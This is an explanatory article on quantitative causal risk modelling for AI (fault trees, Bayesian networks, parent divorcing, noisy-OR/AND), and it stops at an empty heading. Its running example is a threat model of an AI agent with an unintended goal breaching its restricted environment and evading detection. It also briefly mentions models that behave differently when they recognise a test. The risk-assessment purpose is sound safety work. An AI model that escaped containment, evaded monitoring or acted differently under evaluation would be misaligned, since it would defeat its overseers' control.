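# Building tractable quantitative causal models of AI risk pathways

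## Why causal models of AI risk need so many expert judgements

A causal risk model breaks a path to harm into linked events and gives each event a probability that depends on its causes. Such models are a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed in the mid-twentieth century to estimate the probability of accidents by breaking them into events. Researchers now apply it to AI misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to loss of control, where people can no longer constrain or correct an AI system's behaviour.

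In safety engineering, a hazard is a source of risk, and a risk scenario is the chain of causal steps from the hazard to the harm. The glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the typical AI hazard as a capability, property or tendency of a model that could cause harm. Quantifying a scenario requires a probability for each step under each set of circumstances that matters. Maintenance records often provide these probabilities for a pump or a valve, but comparable records are mostly missing for AI systems, so experts have to estimate them.

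### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst puts an accident at the top and works down through its possible causes, then the causes of those causes, to events simple enough to be assigned probabilities directly. Gates connect the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. If the lower events are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the higher event has probability p₁ × p₂ × … under an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… under an OR gate. Two independent failures with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.01 under AND and 0.19 under OR. The analyst can also use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident, which engineers call minimal cut sets.

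An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, branching at each point where a safeguard may hold or fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model able to devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its branch. With invented values of 0.5 for adaptation, 0.2 for missed detection and 0.05 for reaching critical infrastructure, the worst branch has a probability of 0.005.

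The two kinds of tree are usually used together. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree for each safeguard gives the probability that it fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. It also notes that the methods assume engineers can list the ways of failing in advance, an assumption that suits reactors better than AI. A language model working in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody listed, and its errors may look like correct answers.

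Trees also represent AI capability poorly. A standard gate is all or nothing, and its inputs are events that either happen or do not, whereas an AI system's capability is a matter of degree and may make several steps of a scenario more probable at once. A Bayesian network can represent both the degrees of capability and their effect on several steps.

### Bayesian networks and probability tables

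A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, in which each variable has a probability that depends on its direct causes. A direct cause is called a parent, and the variable it influences is called a child. *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks* (Rohmer, 2020) illustrates this with a small medical network from 1984. Metastatic cancer can lead to a brain tumour and can raise blood calcium. A tumour may show on a scan and may cause severe headaches. Either a tumour or raised calcium can cause a coma, so "coma" has two parents and a probability table of four rows, one for each combination of present and absent. When both are present, the probability of coma is 0.80.

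The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This product lets a network describe its variables with fewer probabilities. Six yes/no variables have 64 joint states, so a full description without a network takes 63 probabilities. The medical network takes 13: one for cancer, two each for tumour, calcium, scan and headache, and four for coma. It needs fewer because each arrow the modeller leaves out is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

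A fault tree is a special case of a Bayesian network. An OR gate with two inputs is a probability table with the entries 0, 1, 1 and 1. A Bayesian network can have 0.8 in place of a 1, but someone must then supply that number.

Once the tables are full, software can also calculate from effects back to causes. A patient's coma raises the probability of a tumour, and a clear scan lowers it again. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for AI partly because of this updating. A modeller can enter a new benchmark score, or the result of a red-team exercise (a simulated attack on the system), at one variable and update the estimates for the rest. But because the network cannot contain loops, a modeller can capture how attackers and defenders adapt to each other only by adding copies of the variables for successive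 periods, which adds more numbers to the tables.

### What "causal" adds

A Bayesian network can describe statistical associations even with some of its arrows reversed, so the arrows need not represent causes. The causal interpretation matters when predicting the effect of an intervention, because observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. For example, a patient without headaches is less likely to have a tumour, but relieving a headache with a painkiller does not affect the tumour.

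The same holds for safeguards. Suppose that an AI system's capability is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and that the probability of a misconfiguration in its restricted computing environment is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 respectively. The probability rises because more capable systems run in more complicated environments. If an auditor inspects the environment and finds no misconfiguration, that is evidence about capability. The probability that capability is high falls from 33% to about 26%, and the estimate of every other danger that grows with capability falls too. If engineers instead correct the configuration themselves, the probability of high capability stays at 33%. The repair closes one route out of the environment but does not affect the other dangers.

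Mathematically, an intervention on a variable deletes the arrows into it and leaves the other variables' probability tables unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, worked out the general rules for such calculations, called do-calculus. For developers or regulators choosing between safeguards, the main benefit of building a causal model is being able to predict what each safeguard would do. Those predictions depend on having the arrows right, and Touzet and colleagues warn that the causal structure is a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully.

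### Counting the numbers

A parameter is one number that data or an expert must supply. For a child with k states, whose n parents have s₁, s₂, …, sₙ states, the count is

(k − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The number of rows in a variable's probability table is the product of its parents' numbers of states. If the variable has k states, each row needs only k − 1 numbers, because the probabilities in a row add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others. A variable without parents, called a root, has one row and needs k − 1 numbers. A yes/no child of two yes/no parents therefore needs 4 numbers, and a three-level child of two three-level parents needs 18, as Rohmer notes. Some publications count every cell of the table, including those that follow by subtraction, which doubles the figure for a yes/no child.

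The number of probabilities needed for a variable grows exponentially with its number of parents. It also grows with the number of states, though only polynomially, as *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) explains. Both kinds of growth cause problems in practice. A three-level child with four three-level parents needs 162 numbers, and adding a fifth such parent raises this to 486. With four parents and five levels for every variable, the table needs 2,500. Working models reach this scale. According to *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (2013), the medical network HEPAR required more than 3,700 numbers.

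A small invented model of loss of control illustrates the burden on experts. A company runs an AI agent inside a restricted computing environment. The model has four root variables, each rated low, medium or high: the AI's capability, the company's safety effort, the size of its monitoring staff and its readiness to respond. The agent may or may not have acquired an unintended goal. Containment may fail through a misconfiguration, a software flaw, excessive permissions or an insider's help, and the probability of each depends on the agent's capability. Whether an incident follows depends on the goal, the breach and how well people detect and respond.

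| Variable | States | Parents | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability, safety effort, monitoring staff, response readiness | 3 each | none | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Unintended goal | 2 | capability, safety effort | 1 × 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Misconfiguration, software flaw, excessive permissions, insider help | 2 each | capability | 4 × (1 × 3) | 12 |
| Containment breached | 2 | misconfiguration, software flaw, excessive permissions, insider help | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 16 |
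| Quality of detection and response | 3 | capability, safety effort, monitoring staff, response readiness | 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 162 |
| Loss-of-control incident | 2 | unintended goal, containment breached, quality of detection and response | 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | | | | **219** |

The twelve variables have 31,104 joint states, so specifying their joint distribution directly would take 31,103 numbers. The network reduces this to 219. The table for a single variable, detection and response, holds 162 of them, almost three quarters, although that variable is not central to the model.

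Elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, multiplies the total again. Formal procedures often require several answers for each number, such as a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and a degree of confidence, and they let experts revise their answers after a discussion. With four answers per number and two rounds, each expert must give 1,752 answers, which would take more than 29 hours at one minute per answer.

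The judgements are also hard to make. For one row of the large table, the expert must estimate the probability that detection and response will be of medium quality, given high capability, low safety effort, a medium-sized staff and high readiness. The expert must then do this for 80 other combinations, many of which differ from the last by one word, and stay consistent across all of them. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) identifies this stage as the most burdensome for experts, because people without training in probability struggle with judgements about many interacting factors. It describes direct elicitation as often intractable and finds that structured protocols for questioning experts reduce the burden only somewhat. A technique may reduce either the number of judgements or their difficulty without reducing the other.

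### Why data cannot fill the tables

When records are plentiful, analysts can fill in a model's probability tables without consulting experts. To estimate a table entry, they take all the cases in which the parent variables had a given combination of states and calculate the share in which the child variable had a given state. Rohmer cites a fire-safety model whose builders filled its tables from more than a million simulation results. In health care, routine patient surveys sometimes provide enough data.

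Estimating a probability table from data requires separate cases for each row. The table for detection and response has 81 rows, so ten cases per row would take 810 records even if they were spread evenly, which they never are. Ten cases would still leave a standard error of about 0.16 on a probability near one half. Rows for rare combinations stay empty, and these are often the rows that matter for a severe accident.

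Data on AI risk are flawed as well as scarce. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues distinguish experimental, historical and expert data and find problems with all three. Benchmarks indicate whether a capability exists, but they are a poor measure of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom have enough detail to show what the AI contributed; the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out the AI's part altogether. The catastrophes that the risk models cover have not happened. Baseline data on attacks without AI are also becoming harder to find, because attackers now use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. Touzet and colleagues add that tests under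 nearly real conditions, which might replace the missing historical data, are intractable.

An analyst can combine scarce data with an expert's judgement, usually by treating the judgement as a number of imaginary observations. If an expert puts a probability at 0.2 and the analyst gives this the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 4 successes in 20 trials. Five real trials with 3 successes then move the estimate to 7 in 25, or 0.28. Rohmer reports that on twelve publicly available networks, with samples typically of 50 cases, this kind of estimate did better than one from the data alone. But the gain depends on having some cases in the row of the probability table being estimated. If there are none, the estimate is just the expert's number.

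The workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity and enough familiarity with AI development, and that few people have both. Experts also find it difficult to give informed answers without any data to calibrate on, so judgement cannot entirely replace evidence. A model with fewer and easier questions would let the few qualified people spend their time on the ones they know most about.

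### The regulatory demand

The demand for such models now has legal force in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these obligations, but providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

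The relevant part of the code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to model each systemic risk they identify. Every signatory must consider loss of control, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories must build on risk scenarios and use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The code doesn't name these methods, and its glossary explains "state of the art" only in general terms, as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among researchers that could settle which methods qualify. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also call for risk assessment but leave most of the method undefined.

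Under the code, signatories may express estimates as qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company could comply without filling in a probability table. Touzet and colleagues nevertheless argue for at least some quantification, because numbers let analysts compare scenarios, identify the step at which AI adds most to the danger, and check estimates against later incidents. They also caution that people tend to trust a precise figure more than its basis justifies.

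Workshop participants doubted that greater complexity is worthwhile when evidence is thin, because a detailed model can seem more accurate than it is while its results swing with poorly grounded assumptions. This is a reason to build models that need fewer expert estimates, since estimates are hard to obtain and those from tired experts may be unreliable. But a simpler model may leave out an interaction that matters.

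Any technique that shortens the work should therefore be judged on how many numbers it saves experts from estimating, what it assumes, and whether it overestimates or underestimates risk. The direction of the error deserves as much attention as its size, because an estimate that is too high may delay a useful product or waste money on safeguards, while one that is too low may lead to the release of a dangerous system.

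An ordinary OR gate shows how the tests work. If the modeller uses one to replace the table for "containment breached", all 16 of the table's numbers disappear and 203 remain in the model. This assumes that any one of the four causes always breaches containment and that nothing else ever does. The estimate will be too high if many software flaws go unexploited and too low if there is a fifth cause that nobody thought of, and which error is larger depends on the case. An OR gate doesn't help with detection and response, because staffing, readiness and the other parents of that variable are matters of degree and none is sufficient by itself, so its 162 numbers remain.

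## Simplifying the network before asking for numbers

A modeller can shrink the 162-number table for detection and response by changing the diagram. They can remove a parent, merge some of its levels, group parents under a new variable, or mark rows that are identical or impossible. Each option replaces some probabilities with judgements that experts can give in words, such as which causes matter least and which ones work together. These discussions take little effort, and little work is lost if the experts reject the result.

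### Removing weak parents

Removing an arrow divides the size of the child's table by the number of states the removed parent has. If experts agree that the size of the monitoring staff matters least, dropping it as a parent cuts the table from 162 numbers to 54. Each remaining row then replaces three old rows, and its probabilities should be an average of theirs, weighted by how common each staffing level is. The error is small if the three rows were nearly the same.

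*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* notes that experts can compare the influence of different parents fairly easily, and recommends removing a parent only when its influence is notably low. But experts will probably have typical conditions in mind when they compare. They will then give a low rank to a parent that matters only in rare circumstances, even though a severe accident may require those circumstances. Removing a parent can also remove a safeguard from the model. Without an arrow from staff to detection, the model predicts that hiring more people would not improve detection.

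The error has a clearer direction when the removed parent also influences other variables. Suppose capability is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and at those levels the probability of a containment breach is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 and the probability of poor detection is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. A breach and poor detection then occur together with probability 0.09. If the modeller removes the arrow from capability to detection and uses the average of 0.3 throughout, the joint probability falls to 0.07, because the model no longer reflects that the agents most likely to escape are also the hardest to monitor.

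### Merging states

Giving parents fewer levels also reduces the number of rows in a child's table. Cutting all four parents of detection and response from three levels to two would reduce its table to 32 numbers, which is a larger reduction than removing one parent would achieve. A modeller can also merge a parent's levels for one child only, by giving the same values to rows in that child's table that differ only in those levels. The parent keeps its original levels for its other children.

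Merging is harmless if the merged levels have the same effect on the child. Otherwise the merged row is an average, and the right average depends on how often each level occurs. Suppose that a breach can be partial, where the agent reaches the company's internal network, or full, where it reaches the internet. The probability of an incident is 0.01 without a breach, 0.2 after a partial breach and 0.8 after a full one. The company runs two agents equally often:

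| Agent | No breach | Partial breach | Full breach | Probability of an incident | Same, from a yes/no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.116 | 0.191 |
| More capable | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.266 | 0.191 |

A model that records only whether a breach occurred gives both agents a breach probability of 0.4 and can assign only one average danger to all breaches. Its estimate of 0.191 is correct across the two agents together but 28% too low for the more capable agent, because the model does not distinguish getting part of the way out from getting out completely. Adding the partial level to the network would require 22 more numbers, 16 in the breach table and 6 in the incident table.

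### Grouping parents under a new variable

Parent divorcing keeps every parent but places a new variable between some of them and the child. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* credits the method to a 1989 paper by Olesen and colleagues. For detection and response, the modeller might group safety effort and capability under "visibility", meaning how easily people can see what the agent is doing, and monitoring staff and response readiness under "response capacity". Both new variables have three levels.

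| Variable | Parents | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | capability, safety effort | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| Response capacity | monitoring staff, response readiness | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| Quality of detection and response | visibility, response capacity | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| **Total** | | | **54** |

Pairing the causes reduces the 162 numbers to 54 and the total for the whole network from 219 to 111. This is the same reduction as removing a parent would give, but all four causes still have an effect. Each question is also easier because the expert has to consider two conditions at once instead of four. The reduction is much smaller when variables have only two states. Pairing the four yes/no causes of a containment breach in the same way would reduce 16 numbers to 12.

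The modeller loses detail about how parents in different groups interact, because their influence now has to pass through the three levels of each new variable. Suppose experts rate visibility as medium both for a weak agent with little safety effort and for a strong agent with a great deal. With a small staff, the probability of good detection is 0.3 in both cases. A large staff raises it to 0.8 for the weak agent, whose actions people can follow, but only to 0.4 for the strong one, which acts too fast for them. The divorced network has a single row for medium visibility with a large staff, and that row will contain about 0.6 if the two cases are equally common.

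This changes which safeguard looks better. Suppose the company could instead buy an automatic shutdown tool that raises the probability of good detection for the strong agent by 0.2. The larger staff raises it by only 0.1, but the estimate from the network is 0.3, so the company hires people and overestimates its own safety.

Pairing capability with monitoring staff, and safety effort with readiness, would preserve this interaction and still require 54 numbers. *Structural Refinement* advises grouping the parents that interact most. Four parents can be paired in only three ways, so a modeller can go through all three with experts before asking for any probabilities. Where data exist, algorithms can choose the groups, typically by how similar the parents are. The same review cites *Theoretical foundations for parent divorcing transformations in Bayesian networks* (2025) as an example of this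 work.

Divorcing can also weaken the effect of a safeguard. If high readiness raises the probability of strong response capacity by 0.5, and strong capacity raises the probability of good detection by 0.5, high readiness raises the probability of good detection by only 0.25. Experts who give cautious answers at both stages may not notice how weak the combined effect is, so it's worth calculating a few rows of the original table from the new tables and asking the experts whether they believe the results.

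#### When divorcing is exact

For each of the nine combinations of capability and safety effort, the original table has a set of nine rows, one for each combination of staff and readiness. If no more than three of these sets are different, a visibility variable with three levels can reproduce them all exactly. Staff and readiness must meet the same condition. An intermediate variable that depends on its parents probabilistically can also reproduce some other tables, because it can mix the three basic sets in different proportions.

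The simplest exact case is a rule that can be applied in stages. "A or B or C or D" is the same as "(A or B) or (C or D)", so an OR gate over four causes can be split into smaller gates without loss. The same is true of noisy-OR, its probabilistic version. *Exploiting Causal Independence* uses divorcing in such cases to speed up calculation, giving each new variable the same possible values as the effect.

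*Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* states the general assumption behind grouping, which is that the original parents have no further effect on the child once the levels of the intermediate variables are known. If a fixed rule sets those levels, as in "visibility is low whenever capability is high and safety effort is low", all combinations of parents that lead to the same intermediate levels share one row. A fixed rule for each pair would remove another 36 numbers and leave the network with 75, if experts accept that these rows are identical.

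Intermediate variables can be hard to ask experts about because they often don't correspond to anything anyone has observed. An expert asked for the probability that "visibility" is medium may reasonably want to know what that means. The paper recommends starting with a logical rule agreed in conversation and adding probabilities only if the rule proves too crude. In its example, honey bees may forage less if either rain or wind is heavy, so an OR gate can combine the two.

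### Identical and impossible rows

A parent may matter only in some circumstances, a pattern called context-specific independence. If nobody watches the agent at the lowest staffing level, readiness to respond makes no difference at that level. In the original table for detection and response, 27 rows would then collapse into 9, saving 36 numbers. In the divorced version, this would save only 4 numbers because the table for response capacity is already small. Removing the arrow from readiness altogether would save more, but it would also make readiness irrelevant at the higher staffing levels.

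Structural zeros are entries that the modeller sets to zero because the combination is impossible. If a loss-of-control incident required both an unintended goal and a breach of containment, nine of the twelve rows in its table would be zero and experts would have to estimate only three. This simplification is valid only if the other combinations really are impossible. Suppose the agent has an unintended goal with probability 0.05, containment fails independently with probability 0.2, and the two together lead to an incident with probability 0.3. This route contributes 0.003 to the probability of an incident. If an agent without such a goal also causes an incident in one breach out of a hundred, that route contributes another 0.0019, and setting it to zero would leave out almost two fifths of the total.

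An entry fixed at zero also stays at zero no matter what incidents people later report. Giving the nine rows one small shared probability requires only one number and allows the route's probability to be revised. With that change and the merged rows for low staffing, the network needs 99 numbers.

### How the methods compare on a known table

*Structural Refinement* tests several methods on a table whose true values are known. The table comes from a medical network built on about 205,000 health records from Spain. It gives the probability of anxiety for each combination of hypertension, sex, depression and sleep duration, which takes 24 rows with one number each. For each method, the paper searches for the structure and numbers that come closest to the true table, then adds up the differences in probability over all the rows.

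| Method | Numbers needed | Total error | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents grouped under shared mechanisms | 14 | 0.370 | 0.015 |
| Two parents divorced through a fixed rule | 8 | 0.507 | 0.021 |
| A separate mechanism for each parent | 9 | 0.552 | 0.023 |
| One parent removed | 12 | 0.649 | 0.027 |
| All parents combined into one yes/no variable | 2 | 1.269 | 0.053 |

Divorcing requires fewer numbers than removing a parent and produces a smaller error. It also does slightly better than giving each parent an independent mechanism, as noisy-OR and related models do, although the paper's discussion ranks the two the other way round. The best divorced version also merged the states of sleep duration into two, "more than nine hours" or not, and joined that variable to hypertension through an AND gate.

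These errors are the smallest each method could achieve, because the test fitted everything to the true table. Experts without such a table would have to find the structure themselves, which may be the harder part. Combining all the parents into one yes/no variable requires only two probabilities, but the 24 rows can be divided between "yes" and "no" in 8,388,607 ways. Few experts would have proposed the most accurate model in the test, which put hypertension in one group and the other three causes in another, with anxiety occurring only when the first group's mechanism was on and the second's was off.

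The test covers one table, and its measure of error suits common outcomes better than rare ones. An average error of 0.02 matters little if the true probability is 0.5, but it is half of a true probability of 0.04. The paper uses a measure that puts less weight on extreme probabilities, partly because experts cannot estimate them accurately. In models of catastrophe the important probabilities are often extreme, so the methods might rank differently there.

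Its advice is to remove weak parents first, then try divorcing or independent mechanisms, and allow more interaction only where the simpler structure leaves out something important. The choice can differ between variables in the same network.

### How finely to divide a scenario

Parent divorcing adds a variable so that each question involves fewer variables. Modellers face a similar choice for the scenario as a whole, between asking about one broad step and asking about several narrow ones.

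*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives arguments for and against breaking a model into narrow steps. A narrow step is easier to estimate, because the expert doesn't have to combine several factors mentally into one number. It's also easier to connect to evidence, since benchmarks usually test narrow capabilities, and it shows more precisely where a safeguard would help. On the other hand, an expert asked the broad question of whether a state-backed attacker will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, while a model that lists the possible ways in will miss some of them.

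For example, an expert might put the attacker's overall chance of success at 0.6. If the model contains only phishing and software flaws, each with an independent 0.3 chance of working, the combined figure is 0.51. The missing 0.09 comes from routes such as bribed staff or compromised suppliers, which the expert counted but didn't name.

Narrow questions also let experts imagine different attacks. Suppose one expert pictures a slow, careful intruder with a 0.2 chance of getting in and a 0.9 chance of then avoiding detection. Another pictures a fast, noisy intruder with the chances reversed. Both believe the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.18. Averaging their answers at each step gives 0.55 and 0.55, whose product is about 0.30, well above either expert's estimate. *A Methodology* avoids this error by drawing all the values for each simulated run from a single expert. This doesn't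 prevent errors when the same expert pictures a careful intruder at the first step and a noisy one at the second.

Jackson and colleagues find general agreement that many models should show a causal sequence from hazard to harm, but significant disagreement about how detailed it should be. Participants in their 2026 workshop expressed doubts about complexity. A coarser model also has fewer pairs of parameters whose correlation could be misjudged, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, which is seldom justified when the same AI system helps at several steps.

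Workshop participants leaned towards using several models with different structures and levels of detail. If a coarse model and a detailed one both rank the same safeguard first, that agreement is useful even when their estimates of the damage differ. Participants also saw value in combining weak sources of evidence to reach at least the right order of magnitude. The authors still list criteria for choosing the level of detail as a research priority, so modellers have to rely on working rules for now.

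*A Methodology* supplies a set of these. It first separates how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm follows. For misuse it then splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI may both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. The probability of success gets the finest division, under five rules:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover all the ways in which AI makes a difference.
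- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.
- Leave out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary.
- Leave out steps that can fail only for reasons already counted earlier.
- Stop when choosing particular sub-steps would add more error than letting experts consider all the routes together.

The third and fourth rules guard against underestimating risk. An unnecessary step with a probability of 0.7 lowers the final estimate by 30%, and counting the same 0.5 chance of detection at two steps halves it.

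The fifth rule typically applies when data exist on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. A company might know from tests how often agents breach its restricted environment without knowing which weakness they used. It could then drop the four causes and ask only for the probability of a breach at each level of capability. This takes 3 numbers instead of 28 and reduces the divorced network from 111 numbers to 86. But the company could no longer use the network to predict what correcting a misconfiguration would achieve, so it would need to keep the four causes if it were choosing between repairs.

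## Combining independent causes with noisy-OR and noisy-AND

Keeping all four causes of a containment breach in the network requires a table of 16 probabilities. Noisy-OR calculates that table from five, one for each cause and one for everything the model leaves out. It works like an OR gate, except that a cause that is present produces the effect only with a certain probability. A formula combines these probabilities when several causes are present.

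### Deriving the formula

Suppose a misconfiguration is the only thing wrong with the agent's restricted environment. It leads to a breach unless something blocks it; for instance, the agent may never come across it. If a misconfiguration alone leads to a breach with probability 0.30 (its link probability), something blocks it with probability 0.70. Similarly, a software flaw with a link probability of 0.20 is blocked with probability 0.80.

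Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, sets out the two assumptions behind the rule and credits the rule itself to Pearl. Each cause must have some probability of producing the effect alone, and that probability must stay the same whichever other causes are present. When both faults are present, containment holds only if something blocks each of them. The blocks are independent, so this has probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and a breach has probability 0.44. If the causes that are present have link probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then

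P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

So far a breach is impossible when none of the four causes is present, which would be true only if the list of causes were complete. The leak, the probability that the effect occurs when none of the modelled causes is present, allows for the rest. It enters the formula as one more cause that is always there:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

With link probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 and a leak of 0.02, the formula fills all 16 rows, including these:

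| Causes present | Calculation | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Misconfiguration | 1 − 0.98 × 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Misconfiguration, software flaw | 1 − 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Excessive permissions, insider help | 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.16 |
| All four | 1 − 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.53 |

This takes the divorced network from 111 numbers to 100. The saving is larger for variables with more parents. Drużdżel's lecture slides, *Canonical Models*, describe 10 to 15 parents as "not uncommon". A yes/no child with that many parents would need 1,024 to 32,768 numbers, but only 11 to 16 using noisy-OR with a leak. The questions also become easier, because the expert pictures one fault at a time.

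A small leak can matter a great deal when the modelled causes are rare. If each of the four faults is present, independently, in 5% of environments, the overall probability of a breach is about 0.051. Setting the leak to zero, as some models of AI-enabled attacks do, lowers that probability to 0.032.

Modellers can also use the leak to remove a weak parent more cleanly. In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (1994) fold a removed cause into the leak, weighted by how often the cause occurs. If an insider helps in 5% of cases, dropping that cause raises the leak from 0.020 to about 0.022, and the overall probability of a breach stays the same. This method is exact only if the removed cause is independent of those that remain. In the example network, all four faults depend on the agent's capability, so the result would be approximate.

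Drużdżel advises checking three conditions before using noisy-OR: each parent can affect the child when the others are absent, the parents act through independent mechanisms, and any unmodelled causes are independent of the modelled ones. Few real cases fully meet all three. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses noisy-OR to model diseases, acknowledging that the causes probably interact but treating the rule as a good approximation.

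### Two ways to ask for a link probability

Once a model has a leak, an expert can understand "the probability of a breach if there is only a misconfiguration" in two ways. Henrion's question supposes that the other modelled causes are absent, and leaves unmodelled causes free to act. The alternative, from F. J. Díez, supposes that the unmodelled causes are absent too. Drużdżel shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent, provided the modeller uses the right formula with each. Díez's answers go into the formula above. Henrion's answers already contain the leak, so the modeller has to take it out of each one:

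P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − h₁)/(1 − leak) × (1 − h₂)/(1 − leak)…

Suppose the leak is 0.2 and the expert answers 0.3. If the expert was answering Henrion's question, the probability of a breach with that cause alone is 0.30. A modeller who puts the answer into Díez's formula gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, which counts the leak twice. The opposite mistake gives 0.30 when the correct probability is 0.44.

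The error grows with the number of causes. With four causes, the same leak, and an answer of 0.3 to Henrion's question for each cause, the correct combined probability is 0.53, but the wrong formula gives 0.81. The error is smaller when the leak is small. For example, the breach table used Díez's version, and treating its link probabilities as answers to Henrion's question would lower the probability with all four causes present only from 0.53 to 0.49.

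Henrion's question is closer to what people can observe. A security team can count breaches in environments where a misconfiguration was the only known fault, but it can't count cases in which no unknown fault was present. Answers to Henrion's question can also be checked against the leak probability, since an answer below it would mean that the fault makes a breach less likely. However, there is some experimental evidence that people answer Díez's question more accurately. The same experiment suggests that, if a process follows the noisy-OR assumptions, people describe it more accurately by giving link probabilities than by filling in the whole table. With either question, the modeller should state what the expert is to assume about causes outside the model.

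### Requirements and safeguards

Some events need several conditions at once. By De Morgan's law, "A and B" is equivalent to "not (not-A or not-B)", so a modeller can build a noisy-AND by swapping present and absent for every variable and applying noisy-OR to the result. Missing requirements then become the causes of failure. The modeller gives each requirement the probability that its absence alone prevents the effect, and sets the leak to the probability that the effect does not occur even when every requirement is met.

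For example, suppose a loss-of-control incident normally requires an unintended goal, a containment breach and weak detection. With all three in place, an incident follows with probability 0.5. The absence of the goal prevents it with probability 0.95, the absence of a breach with probability 0.98, and good detection with probability 0.80. If an agent with an unintended goal breaches containment under good detection, the probability of an incident is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If an agent without such a goal breaches containment under weak detection, the probability is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. This model needs four numbers instead of the eight in a full conditional probability table, and none of the eight probabilities has to be zero.

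Noisy-AND assumes that whatever makes up for one missing requirement doesn't help with another. Suppose an attacker can't write malware and knows nothing about the target network, but has a 0.1 probability of overcoming each gap. Noisy-AND multiplies these probabilities, giving 0.01 for overcoming both. If a single AI assistant could fill both gaps, the true probability might be close to 0.1.

Safeguards need a further extension, because each cause in a noisy-OR can only raise the probability of the effect. *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences* (Maaskant and Druzdzel, 2008) combines noisy-OR and noisy-AND in a DeMorgan gate. The gate calculates the noisy-OR over the causes, then multiplies the result by (1 − d) for each inhibitor present, where d is the probability that the inhibitor stops the effect. To find d, the modeller asks for p, the probability of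 the effect with a cause alone, and q, the probability with both that cause and the inhibitor, and calculates d = 1 − q/p.

Suppose the company installs a tool that isolates the environment at the first sign of trouble and stops 60% of breaches, whatever their cause. With all four faults present, the probability of a breach falls from 0.53 to 0.21. If the company instead installs a second tool that stops 60% of attempts to exploit software flaws, one link probability falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the probability of a breach falls only to 0.46. A modeller who treats the second tool as an inhibitor of the whole gate will greatly overstate its value, so the expert has to specify which causes a safeguard acts on.

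The gate also covers factors whose absence acts as a cause, which Maaskant and Druzdzel call barriers. Their example is regular exercise, which lowers the probability of heart disease but cannot prevent it.

### Effects with several levels

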